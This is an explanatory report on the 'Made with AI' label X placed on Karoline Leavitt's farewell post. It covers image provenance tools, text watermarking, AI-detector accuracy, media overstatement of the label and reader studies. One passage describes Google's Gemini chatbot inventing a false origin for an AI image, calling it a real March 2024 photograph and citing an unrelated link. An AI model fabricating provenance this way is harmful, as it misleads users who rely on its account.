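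On 2 December, Meta announced new rules that treat small edits more leniently. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that realistic AI-generated images must have a label, but images with minimal edits need not. Creators can ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake. The photograph of the two people would probably be exempt, although Meta's software would have to recognise that removing one stranger is a minimal edit.

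Google's tools had a related problem in October. The company opened SynthID.com, a public site for checking images and videos, on 7 October. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested Google's tools with an image he had made in Gemini of Trump and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's mascot. When he uploaded it to the Gemini chatbot, the chatbot correctly classified it as AI-generated or AI-edited, but also described it as a real photograph from March 2024 into which someone had inserted Grimace. Novak found no such photograph, and the link given as the source led to a different picture of the two men.

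The chatbot, Gemini, mistook a wholly invented scene for a photograph with one addition. The checking site did not make this mistake, and the case did not involve a real photograph that Google had wrongly marked. But it shows how hard it can be to tell which parts of an image are real, even when you know AI was involved. Journalists looking at Leavitt's pictures risked the opposite mistake of taking a retouched photograph for an invented one.

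Novak tested the site with a similar image from Grok. The site found no SynthID watermark and described the image as unlikely to have come from a company that uses SynthID, with a warning that another company's tool could have made it. That was correct, but a hurried visitor could easily take it to mean that the image wasn't made with AI. Novak also mentions a Reuters investigation that found Meta's detector sometimes missed images from Meta's own AI tools.

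The only evidence of false positives on X is the complaints that Roboin Blog collected. Proving that X was wrong would take roughly the untouched original, a full list of edits and the labelled post, and no user has publicly produced all three. Instagram has made such errors, so X probably has too, but nobody outside X can say how often.

### Leavitt's photographs

No forensic check of Leavitt's two photographs is publicly known. The Daily Beast compared the first with the Getty Images picture and listed fuller hair, higher cheekbones, a narrower chin, a slimmer waist and a larger chest. The article's text described her appearance as "slightly altered", which would mean an edit to a real picture, but a caption said the photograph "appears to be AI-generated", which suggests that the scene may never have happened.

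The listed differences fit a real photograph at least as well. Long before generative AI, retouching programs could reshape a waist or chin by stretching and squeezing the existing pixels. If someone had retouched the picture that way, its Content Credentials should contain no AI code for the edit, and X would have had no reason to label the picture because of it. An AI tool for sharpening or enlarging pictures could also have changed her face without anyone intending it, since some of these tools add details that the original lacks. The second photograph, which the article did not examine, could equally have triggered the label.

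The original files would be the best evidence. If they still contain Content Credentials, a reader program could list the edits. Copies saved from X are less useful because social networks often recompress pictures and drop metadata, but a SynthID watermark would probably survive. Google had offered a watermark check in Gemini since late 2025, and EBU Spotlight notes that OpenAI released its own checking tool in 2026. A reporter could have checked both photographs with these tools that afternoon, and still could. A watermark would show that somebody had used one of the participating AI tools, but not whether they had invented the scene or erased a bystander. If there were no watermark, the label could still have come from one of many other tools, the text, or a mistake.

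## Whether the text could have triggered the label

Leavitt's text would have given X's software much less evidence of AI use than her photographs would. A photograph reaches X as a file, which may contain Content Credentials. Text typed or pasted into the posting box reaches X as plain characters, with no record of the program that produced them. If a chatbot drafted a paragraph of the farewell and a staff member copied it into X, the software could detect this only from the wording.

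Software can either test the words for a watermark, which in text is a statistical pattern in word choice, or run an AI detector, which estimates from the style whether a model wrote them. The manual switch also covers text and doesn't require either check.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next word is, then uses a random number to pick one of the likely ones. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and most readers wouldn't care which. A long text contains many such choices, and a watermark is a pattern left in them.

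Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method replaces the ordinary random number with one that depends on a secret key and the last few words. A simplified version has three steps:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word at random, following its own probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
2. A formula combines the key, the preceding words and each candidate, and gives the candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
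3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, the model picks one of the two at random.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time, the model draws the same word twice, and that word scores 1 in half of these cases. The rest of the time it draws both words, and the chance that at least one of them scores 1 is three in four. The chance that the chosen word scores 1 is therefore:

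½ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 0.625

Without the watermark, it would be 0.5. The model still uses "grey" as often as "overcast" in the long run, because the scores change with the preceding words. The real system runs many rounds of this contest for every word, which strengthens the pattern.

To test a text, a program with the key recalculates the score of each word and counts the ones. In unmarked text, about half the words should score 1. If 60% do in marked text, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on length:

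| Text | Words scoring 1 | Expected by chance | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 30 | 25 | about 1 in 10 |
| 200 words | 120 | 100 | about 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 words | 600 | 500 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 words, the second half rewritten by a person | 550 | 500 | about 1 in 1,200 |

The surplus of ones grows in proportion to the length of the text, but random variation grows only with its square root. Five extra ones in 50 words could easily be luck, but 100 extra in 1,000 words could not. SynthID-Text gets more information from each word than this simplified version, so it needs less text, but short passages are still the hardest to detect.

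Rewriting replaces marked words with words that score 1 only half the time. Each word's score also depends on the few words before it, so one new word can scramble the scores of the next few. Small changes scattered through a text therefore weaken the watermark more than their number suggests.

Some text has little pattern from the start. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which "Mathematica" has to follow "Principia". Both draws produce the same word, so the key has no effect on the choice.

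### The Claude watermark and the farewell

On 12 August, the day of Leavitt's farewell post, Axios published *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), about Anthropic's plan to watermark Claude's text. The article reported that a detected mark might mean only that Claude had proofread, formatted or translated human writing.

Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, objected that Claude's watermark would end up on "anything the model touched", including a corrected comma. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reported that some Claude users worried about how other people would interpret marked text. A person who quotes a passage from Claude could also carry the watermark into their own document.

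Anthropic's explanation of 14 August partly answers the complaint. The watermark can only affect words that Claude chooses, and in a proofread text nearly all the words are the writer's. If Claude makes 12 free choices while correcting a 400-word statement, the simplified method would produce between seven and eight 1s instead of six, a difference that no test could tell from chance. A translation is different, because Claude chooses every word. So the critics are right that proofreading can leave a mark, but after a light correction the mark will usually be too faint to detect. After a heavy edit it may be detectable, and the test can't distinguish a heavily edited text from one that Claude wrote from scratch.

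None of this is likely to have affected the farewell, because Anthropic had barely started watermarking Claude's output. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI and the law, reproduced the company's notice on 11 August. In it, Anthropic promised that models launched in the European Union on or after 2 August would have watermarks from the first day. United Nations University noted that older models were not yet covered. Stan wrote that Anthropic had begun marking Claude's output on 2 August, but Anthropic was still writing about "future Claude models" twelve days later. If someone drafted Leavitt's message with Claude, they almost certainly used a model that left no watermark.

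X also had no known way to check. The test requires the key, and on 14 August Anthropic had not yet released a detection service. By December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company had added watermarks to many older models and was letting selected organisations, including media outlets and fact-checkers, test texts privately. A newsroom with access could test the farewell today, but a negative result would be very weak evidence about a text from before the watermark. Google's chatbot, Gemini, is a slightly better candidate because Google had a text watermark earlier. X would have needed Google's help to detect that watermark, and there is no sign that X had any.

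The EU's AI Act, the law behind Anthropic's plan, treats AI-written and AI-corrected text differently. Article 50 requires AI providers to mark generated text in a way that machines can detect, but Stan points out that it exempts help with standard editing, for which the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text generally applies only to published text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed or editorially controlled the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. An AI-written novel or advertisement needs no such notice. Even under these rules, a press secretary could publish an AI-drafted farewell without a label if she or her staff had properly reviewed it and taken responsibility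 for it.

### How accurate text detectors are

An AI detector looks for habits of style, so it doesn't need a key. Anthropic mentions two habits that people associate with chatbots, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the theory that models choose predictable words. Others, like the detectors for pictures, learn from large collections of examples. The best detectors are now very good at distinguishing text that a person wrote alone from text that a model wrote alone.

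*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. The commercial detector Pangram caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers only asked for a judgement, did equally well, though it wrongly flagged one human-written text. The documents averaged 751 words, so these results may not hold for an ordinary post on X.

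In smaller tests, the leading detectors also rarely misclassified human writing as AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human-written texts. But a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate would have about a one-in-seven chance of making no errors.

Edited text is much harder to detect. Desai and colleagues' sample of 860 documents included human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, some so lightly that only about 2% of the words had changed. The best general-purpose models detected AI involvement in 77% to 81% of the polished texts, and ProseLens, a detector trained for the task, did so in 48%. Pangram had no score in this category because it does not count very light polishing as AI assistance.

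Whether light polishing should count as AI writing is partly a matter of definition, and detectors have disagreed about it. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small language model made extremely minor changes to texts written by people. ZeroGPT then flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. The exact rates are out of date because they come from early-2025 versions of the detectors. But if "AI-written" means that a model composed the text, most of those flags were misleading.

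Formal writing causes both false positives and false negatives. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on the abstracts of scientific papers, which are short and densely written. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. But it classified AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human at rates ranging from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the rate depended strongly on which model rewrote them.

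Free detectors can also make the opposite mistake and flag large amounts of human writing as AI-generated. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, all from before ChatGPT's release or the weeks just after it. One detector flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none. They then compared each manuscript with a version that a professional human editor had corrected. The editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The authorship was the same in both versions, so these two detectors were reacting to how polished the writing was.

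Leading commercial detectors respond to vocabulary too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero scores each had a correlation of roughly 0.3 with the proportion of long or academic words in a text. This modest correlation doesn't necessarily mean the detectors are wrong, since AI models may use more of these words. But it does mean that a formal statement tends to get a slightly higher AI score than a chatty one.

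Error rates also depend on which results count as a flag. GPTZero sorts texts into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human", and gives a confidence level for each result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on university application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when counting only confident "AI" results. The rate was about ten times higher when "Mixed" and less confident results were also counted. A website that uses a yes-or-no label has to choose which results trigger it, and users usually can't see what the website chose.

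Two good detectors can also disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged, GPTZero classified 108 as human. The detectors disagreed on only 10 of another 500 articles that Pangram considered human. Press statements, like news articles, are formal, short and often the work of several people, so a single detector result on Leavitt's message would deserve some caution. No outlet is known to have published such a result.

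### What a flag would be worth

Suppose that AI wrote 20% of political farewell statements, and that a detector catches 90% of those. Out of 1,000 statements, 200 are AI-written and the detector flags 180 of them. How far to trust a flag then depends on how many of the 800 human-written statements it flags as well:

| False-positive rate | AI-written statements flagged | Human-written statements flagged | Share of flags that are right |
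|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 16 | 180 ÷ 196 = 92% |
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% |

At 10%, nearly a third of the people the detector flags have written their own statements. At the 0.02% that Pangram achieved on scientific abstracts, a flag would almost always be right. The general formula, with p for the share of AI-written statements, s for the share of those that the detector catches and f for the false-positive rate, is:

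share of flags that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many political farewells AI writes. It is plausible for social media in general. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's scanning tool had flagged over 18% of posts since mid-July, and 42% of LinkedIn posts. GPTZero sells detectors, and these figures include false flags. If the true share for farewells were 5%, a flag from the detector with the 2% false-positive rate would be right about 70% of the time instead of 92%.

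The calculation also treats every statement as either human-written or AI-written. A farewell that Leavitt wrote and a chatbot shortened would fit neither category, and detectors disagree most on this kind of text.

### Dashes and stock phrases

People who judge a text by eye often take long dashes and polished clichés as signs of AI, and Leavitt's message has both. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt is leaving the Trump administration* (2026) quotes a 73-word sentence explaining her decision. It contains a long dash, a list of three ("time, energy, and attention") and the phrase "embark on a new chapter".

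But politicians and their staff wrote like this long before chatbots, which learned to write from texts like theirs. Leavitt called her job "the honor and adventure of a lifetime". Trump fired his attorney general, Pam Bondi, earlier in the year, and Raw Story's *Pam Bondi makes her first statement after being fired* reports that she described leading his public-safety efforts as "the honor of a lifetime". Both women may have used AI, but neither would have needed it to come up with that phrase.

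A sign of AI writing is useful only if it is much more common in AI-written texts than in human ones. Suppose that 60% of AI-written farewells and 40% of human-written ones contain a long dash. Among the 1,000 statements, 120 AI-written and 320 human-written ones would have a dash. Seeing a dash should then raise the probability of AI from 20% to 27%, which is too little to justify an accusation. Several signs together would be stronger evidence, but not if they all come from the same habit. A speechwriter who likes formal prose will probably use dashes, lists of three and clichés together.

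Other small details suggest that a person wrote the text. The long sentence begins "The truth is since returning", without the comma that a chatbot would probably have put after "is". The Daily Signal's *Trump Confirms Karoline Leavitt’s White House Departure* quotes her warning about an "increasingly extremist Democrat Party". Republicans often use "Democrat Party" as a slight, whereas a chatbot would normally write "Democratic Party" unless asked otherwise. These details are no better evidence than the dash, since a person may have added them to an AI draft or given the chatbot an older speech to imitate.

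### Whether X scanned text

The strongest claim that X might have scanned Leavitt's words comes from The Daily Beast, which says that X lets users disclose AI themselves and also uses "detection software which scans posts for signs of AI generation". The article gives no source for this, and "scans posts" could loosely describe software that checks only the pictures in a post.

More specific evidence indicates that the automatic labels came from images. Roboin Blog says the system checks the images attached to a post. On 24 March, Roboin (2026) also corrected an earlier article to say that X now labelled images automatically. The internal name of X's notice includes "C2PA", which also suggests images, since pasted text has no Content Credentials. The phrase "AI-generated media" in X's developer documentation suggests the same.

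Some evidence leaves open the possibility that the text triggered the label. Nikita Bier had shown an interest in AI-written text before the label came out. The "other signals" in his March announcement, which 404 Media quoted, could cover many methods, although he was talking about war videos. That same month, Social Media Today reported that X's code contained an "AI content detected" alert, apparently for people about to post or repost something, but it did not say that the alert would respond to text.

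The newsletter platform Substack does scan text and is open about it. On 21 July, its chief executive announced in *Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026) that readers could use Pangram to estimate how much of a text involved AI. According to the trade publication Net Influencer, the tool works only on texts of more than 100 words and only when a reader asks, and writers can flag or remove results they think are wrong.

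Labeling AI-written text would be harder on X, where many posts are far shorter than 100 words and the label appears to everyone without a request. Even a very low false-positive rate would put the label under many human-written posts. Users would have noticed "Made with AI" under posts with no picture or video, and probably complained loudly. Roboin Blog's collection of complaints about automatic labels mentions no text-only posts.

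X probably did not scan text for AI when Leavitt resigned, but this is not proven because X has not published its criteria. Someone could have tested it in August by publishing a few long chatbot-written posts without attachments and checking for a label, but no such test is known. If Leavitt's label did refer to the message, somebody involved in publishing it most likely turned the label on by hand.

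## How news outlets reported the label

Only a few news outlets reported the label on Leavitt's farewell post, and most of them lean left. Several of their headlines presented the label as proof that she had used AI, but the articles gave little evidence beyond the label itself. NPR and several conservative outlets covered her resignation without mentioning the label.

### From a label to an accusation

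In his post on X, Drew Harwell stated only the visible fact that Leavitt's message had the label. The news sites' wording went further:

| Wording | Where it appeared | What it adds to the visible fact |
|---|---|---|
| "marked as being 'Made with AI'" | Harwell's post | Nothing |
| "was 'made with AI'" | Raw Story, headline | The label is correct |
| "flagged for being AI" | Burris, headline | The label is about the farewell note itself |
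| "appears to have used AI-generated content" | The Daily Beast, article | Leavitt probably used AI |
| "Busted Using AI" | The Daily Beast, headline | Leavitt used AI, and someone caught her |
| "used AI to craft her farewell" | The Daily Beast, subheading | AI helped to compose the message |

Raw Story, a progressive site, put the words of the label in quotation marks but stated in its headline that the post "was" made with AI. "Was labeled" would have been accurate. The article quotes more than a hundred words of Leavitt's text, including her explanation about her children, before turning to "an easy-to-miss asterisk on her statement". Because it never mentions the photographs, a reader who had not seen the post would naturally conclude that the label referred to the text. The article's only evidence is the posts by Harwell and Latika Bourke, which show only that the post had the label.

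AlterNet, a progressive site with the same owners as Raw Story, published Burris's article under a headline about an "exit note", which also suggests that the label referred to the text. The headline's word "flagged" suggests that someone other than Leavitt detected the AI, but she or a colleague could have turned the label on by hand. In the headline, Leavitt is "torn apart after" the flagging, as if the label had provoked her critics, but the article's summary describes them as "elated to see her go".

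The Daily Beast, a left-leaning site with a tabloid style, had the widest gap between headline and evidence. Its subheading stated that Leavitt had used AI "to craft her farewell", which most people would take to mean that AI helped her write it. The first sentence of the article claims only that she "appears to have used AI-generated content in a statement", which would also fit a retouched photograph. The outlet also asked the White House which part of the post involved AI. If it did not know that, it could not know that AI had crafted the message.

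"Busted" would also be inaccurate if Leavitt or her staff had added the label themselves, because they would have disclosed the use of AI openly and nobody would have caught her. The article also says X "routinely" adds the label to posts that used AI, without mentioning that the label could be a mistake.

The Daily Beast initially cited evidence besides the label, comparing the first photograph with a similar Getty Images picture. It removed the comparison after a few hours, and a later version of the article ends with an editor's note that the story "was updated to incorporate new information about the photo". The caption originally called the picture apparently AI-generated, but now describes it only as part of a post that "warned it was made with AI".

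The Daily Beast did not say what the new information was. Somebody may have supplied the original picture, or an editor may have decided that the comparison was too weak to print. Either way, the outlet kept the accusation in its headline after withdrawing its only independent support for it. The change also made the article more misleading about the text, because without the theory about the photograph, "used AI to craft her farewell" was the only explanation left.

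Atlanta Black Star, a Black-owned news site that covers Trump critically, was more careful, calling her use of AI unsubstantiated. But it too treated the label as a question about her writing, asking whether Leavitt had "relied on smart software for help". It brought up the label right after saying that people had questioned the "sincerity" of her "resignation letter". A retouched photograph would have no bearing on whether she meant what she wrote about her children. Even an AI-drafted paragraph would not settle that, since politicians often sign statements that they fully agree with but someone else drafted. The label takes up two sentences of the article, which is mainly about Trump's joke, two days after the announcement, that Leavitt "likes her children more than she likes Trump".

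### Coverage without the label

Wang's report for *Time* appeared at 4:20 p.m. in Washington, 38 minutes after Leavitt's post and eight seconds before the publication time on AlterNet's article. Wang linked to the post and quoted three passages from it but did not mention the label, which was almost certainly still there. Lee also quoted the post in *Time* that evening and did not comment on how Leavitt had produced it.

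CBS News' *Karoline Leavitt exiting as White House press secretary* (2026), updated at 4:19 p.m., does not mention the label in its headline, summary or opening lines, which cover her departure, her new role as an outside adviser and her family.

Michigan Public's *White House press secretary leaving* (2026) is a copy of NPR's story, updated at 8:23 the next morning. NPR quoted the long sentence in which Leavitt explained her decision and introduced it only as something she had said on social media. The label was gone by then, so a reporter who first opened the post that morning would not have seen it.

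The *Columbia Journalism Review*, a magazine that covers and criticises the press, published *What Karoline Leavitt Leaves Behind* (2026) on 17 August. The article examines her farewell post critically but does not mention the label. It quotes her line about holding the liberal media accountable, calls this "a funny way of looking at it", and argues that a press secretary's job is to inform citizens about what the government does on their behalf.

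None of these outlets has explained why it left out the label. Omitting a small label of unknown meaning is a defensible choice for a reporter with half an hour to write about a resignation. But it left readers of *Time* and NPR with no hint that AI might have written the passage about Leavitt's children. If AI did write it, they would have wanted to know that before taking the passage as a personal account.

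The Daily Beast, Raw Story and AlterNet publish many short articles about what people are discussing on social media, and a label that two reporters had just pointed out suited that format well. Hostility to Leavitt does not by itself explain who covered the label. CJR accuses her of contempt for the media and the public but does not use the label against her. Neither does NPR, whose story recalls that Associated Press reporters lost access to White House events after their agency refused to use the name "Gulf of America", and that journalists have needed an appointment since October 2025 to enter the press office's main work area.

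On 13 August, the fact-checking site Snopes sent out a newsletter about 25 claims concerning Leavitt that it had investigated. It highlighted four, including her false statement that the government had planned to spend $50 million on condoms for Gaza. The label was not among the four. In the same newsletter, Snopes asked whether a picture of Trump hiding in an aircraft catering cart was authentic, so the site routinely checks images. Without help from X or the White House, the label would have been harder to check than an image.

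### Supporters and the conservative press

Conservative outlets wrote warmly about Leavitt's departure and did not mention the label. The Daily Signal quoted her reasons for leaving and her attack on the Democrats. It also quoted two Republicans, Senator Rick Scott of Florida, who called her decision "one to be admired", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who called her "a true professional". Olohan's *Karoline Leavitt Stepping Down As Trump Press Secretary*, in The Daily Wire, quoted the post at length, along with the Trump adviser Alex Bruesewitz, who said she "was the best to do it".

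Two days after the post, the Washington Examiner's *Karoline Leavitt, Trump’s happy warrior* (2026) said that she "didn't spark any major controversies" as press secretary, and that the closest she came was probably describing some members of Generation Z as "lazy". The author either had not heard about the label or did not think it mattered. Little was known about the label, so it would have been reasonable to think it unimportant, but CJR's account of the false claim about Gaza makes it hard to accept that she sparked no major controversies.

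All this praise was for her work and her choice to put her family first. No known supporter defended her against the reports about AI, though the label's vagueness would have been a good defence. A supporter could also have argued that using a chatbot to polish a statement is little different from asking a speechwriter to do it, though this argument is weaker for a farewell than for a policy announcement, because people may expect someone to describe her own feelings in her own words.

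Her allies may have kept quiet because a public rebuttal would have told many more people about the label, and because the label disappeared within hours. As a result, people who followed only conservative media probably never heard of it, while The Daily Beast presented it to its readers as an established fact.

### The White House's own AI images

The label was more interesting because Leavitt worked for an administration that had posted many AI-made pictures, one of which had caused a dispute seven months earlier. According to the Associated Press report *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), the account of Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in Minnesota. The official White House account then posted an altered version in which Levy Armstrong was crying.

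White House officials did not apologise. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote on X that the "memes will continue", and Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, shared a post that mocked the criticism. In effect, they defended the picture as a kind of joke that the administration's followers knew well. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, told Huamani that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise such a picture as a meme at once. He said their grandparents might not, but would ask younger relatives about it "because it looks real". He added that an angry reaction would spread it further.

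The defence is much weaker for this picture than for the cartoonish images the White House had posted before, where it works because hardly anyone could mistake them for photographs. Even in Henry's own example, some viewers would take the picture for a real one, and the alteration misrepresented whether a woman under arrest had cried. David Rand, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, thought that calling the picture a meme was probably meant to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. Michael Spikes, a media literacy researcher at Northwestern University, argued that a government has a responsibility to provide accurate information and loses trust when it shares such pictures.

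Leavitt had also faced questions about Trump's own posts. He shared, and later deleted, an AI-generated video in which a simulated Trump promised every American a card for "med beds", imaginary devices said to cure any disease. When a reporter asked what the president had been trying to communicate, Leavitt called the post "refreshing" and presented it as part of his commitment to transparency, according to Mediaite's *Karoline Leavitt Defends Trump’s Now-Deleted Post About Magic Cure-All ‘Med Beds’*. Openness about the president's interests does not help people who believe the video's offer of a nonexistent treatment, though Leavitt's point has some merit as a description of a president who posts whatever interests him.

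This history made an AI label on Leavitt's post easy to mock, as did her habit of lecturing reporters about accuracy and her claim in the farewell to have ensured that Americans "hear the truth" about Trump's successes. According to Raw Story, people had also mocked her a few days earlier, when cameras caught her notes for attacks on Democrats. A label suggesting that her goodbye was artificial fitted the same joke about scripted lines. The connection with the January picture is an inference, since the articles in The Daily Beast, Raw Story and Atlanta Black Star do not mention it.

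The White House's history of publishing AI-altered pictures is weak evidence about the farewell post. It shows that communications staff were willing to publish such pictures, which makes it somewhat more plausible that one of them ran a photograph of Leavitt through an AI tool. But altering a picture to ridicule an opponent is very different from touching up a portrait, and neither indicates who wrote the text.

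Staff may also publish posts on an official's account. MEAWW's *Leavitt says Trump personally posts on Truth Social* describes a briefing at which a reporter asked whether Trump's new post about the Chagos Islands marked a change in US policy. Leavitt replied that Trump's posts came "straight from the horse's mouth". Days earlier, administration officials had blamed a staff member for a controversial post about Barack Obama on the same account. Both statements could be true if Trump usually writes his own posts and sometimes lets others publish for him. Leavitt also had a staff, so even a correct label would not have shown that she used AI herself.

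## How readers respond to AI labels

Several headlines treated the label on Leavitt's post as proof that AI had written her farewell, and experiments suggest that many readers would assume the same. People who see an unexplained AI label tend to think that AI did all the work, and they believe the content slightly less even when it is true. An AI label on a message of thanks or an apology also makes the sender seem clearly less warm. Many Americans disapprove of campaigns using AI, but learning that a party has done so barely changes their opinion of the party.

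### What people think the label means

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed ten news headlines to about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, who rated how accurate each one seemed and how willing they would be to share it. One group saw no labels. The other groups saw the AI-written headlines labeled as AI-generated, and three of these groups also read an explanation of what the label meant.

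| Explanation of the label | Change in ratings compared with no label (six-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant change |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |

When a label didn't explain how AI was used, people reacted almost exactly as if AI had written everything. Asked what such labels usually mean, they agreed most strongly with "AI wrote the whole article", which averaged 5.11 out of 7, the highest of seven options. People barely minded AI editing, or even an AI first draft, once they knew the label referred only to that, but X doesn't tell readers what its label refers to.

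In a study reported by MIT Sloan, Ziv Epstein, David Rand and two colleagues found that people associate "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI made it, but mostly take terms that mention AI to describe how something was made. "Made with AI" should therefore sound less damning than "manipulated". It is also arguably weaker than "generated by AI", because "with" leaves room for a human author. However, the complaints that led Meta to drop the same wording suggest that many people miss this distinction.

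People also read more into a label than it contains. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants what they had learned about a picture from various labels. The "AI-generated" label was much better than a "misleading" label at helping them understand how the picture was made, which is its purpose. But on average, participants said it also helped them at least somewhat in judging whether the post was true, although the label doesn't indicate that.

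### Belief in labelled posts

In late 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who did not see it. A "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

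The labels helped people in these experiments because the claims were misleading, but labels can also reduce belief in true claims. In an earlier experiment with 1,976 Americans, Altay and Gilardi deliberately mislabelled some human-written headlines as AI-generated. This lowered belief in those headlines by 0.12 to 0.20 points on the six-point scale, depending on the comparison group, while correct AI labels lowered belief by 0.17 points. The effect was similar for true and false headlines. A "false" label on false headlines lowered belief by 0.56 points, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". If X's label on the farewell was a mistake, it probably reduced belief about as much as a correct one would have.

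*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* covers a situation closer to Leavitt's post, which paired an AI-edited photograph with a true announcement. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labels on political news posts made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as they should. But the labels also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when their claims were true. This effect hardly matters for the basic news in Leavitt's post, since Trump had announced her departure minutes earlier and nobody seriously doubted it. It could matter more for her reasons for leaving, because readers had mainly her word for them.

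Readers who believe a message less are not always less influenced by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points and that the label made no difference, although most participants believed the label. The writer's identity matters much more in an account of someone's feelings than in an argument about college sports, which can persuade people whoever wrote it.

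A label on one post could also affect how people see the posts around it. In the *Unintended Consequences* experiments, unlabelled images seemed more authentic when other images had labels. Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect on headlines and found none, perhaps because people are more used to wondering whether a picture is real. The effect would matter in politics. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images from US campaigns as AI, with almost no disclosure. A politician whose post has a label may therefore look less honest than rivals who used AI and did not disclose it.

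### Thanks, apologies and managers' emails

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 280 people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. Each person read one short message in which John thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. For about half the participants, the message ended with a note that AI had helped write parts of it. All participants then rated John's warmth, which includes kindness and trustworthiness, from 1 to 7.

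| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The falls for thanks and apologies are about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations, several times the effect on belief in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because participants knew almost nothing about John beyond a few sentences and the label. The small increases for bragging and blaming could be due to chance. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest fall in either, though probably not one as large as the fall for thanks.

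Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that the label weakens a message as evidence of character. In a separate experiment with 119 people, they asked how likely a warm person would be to write John's message, and how likely a cold person would be. From the two ratings, W and C, they calculated a score:

score = W ÷ (W + C)

If W is 6 and C is 2, the score is 0.75, and the message is good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means the message is not evidence either way. John's apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it. His blaming message scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, which would mean the label also made him seem less cold, but the change was not statistically significant.

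Most participants had a charitable explanation for why John had used AI. The researchers counted 145 mentions of a reason in the answers. Of these, 73 were about needing help to find the right words, while only 11 were about laziness and nine about a lack of regard for the other person. But the label also lowered ratings of his competence, from 4.70 to 4.09, and needing help with words is more awkward for a press secretary than for a friend.

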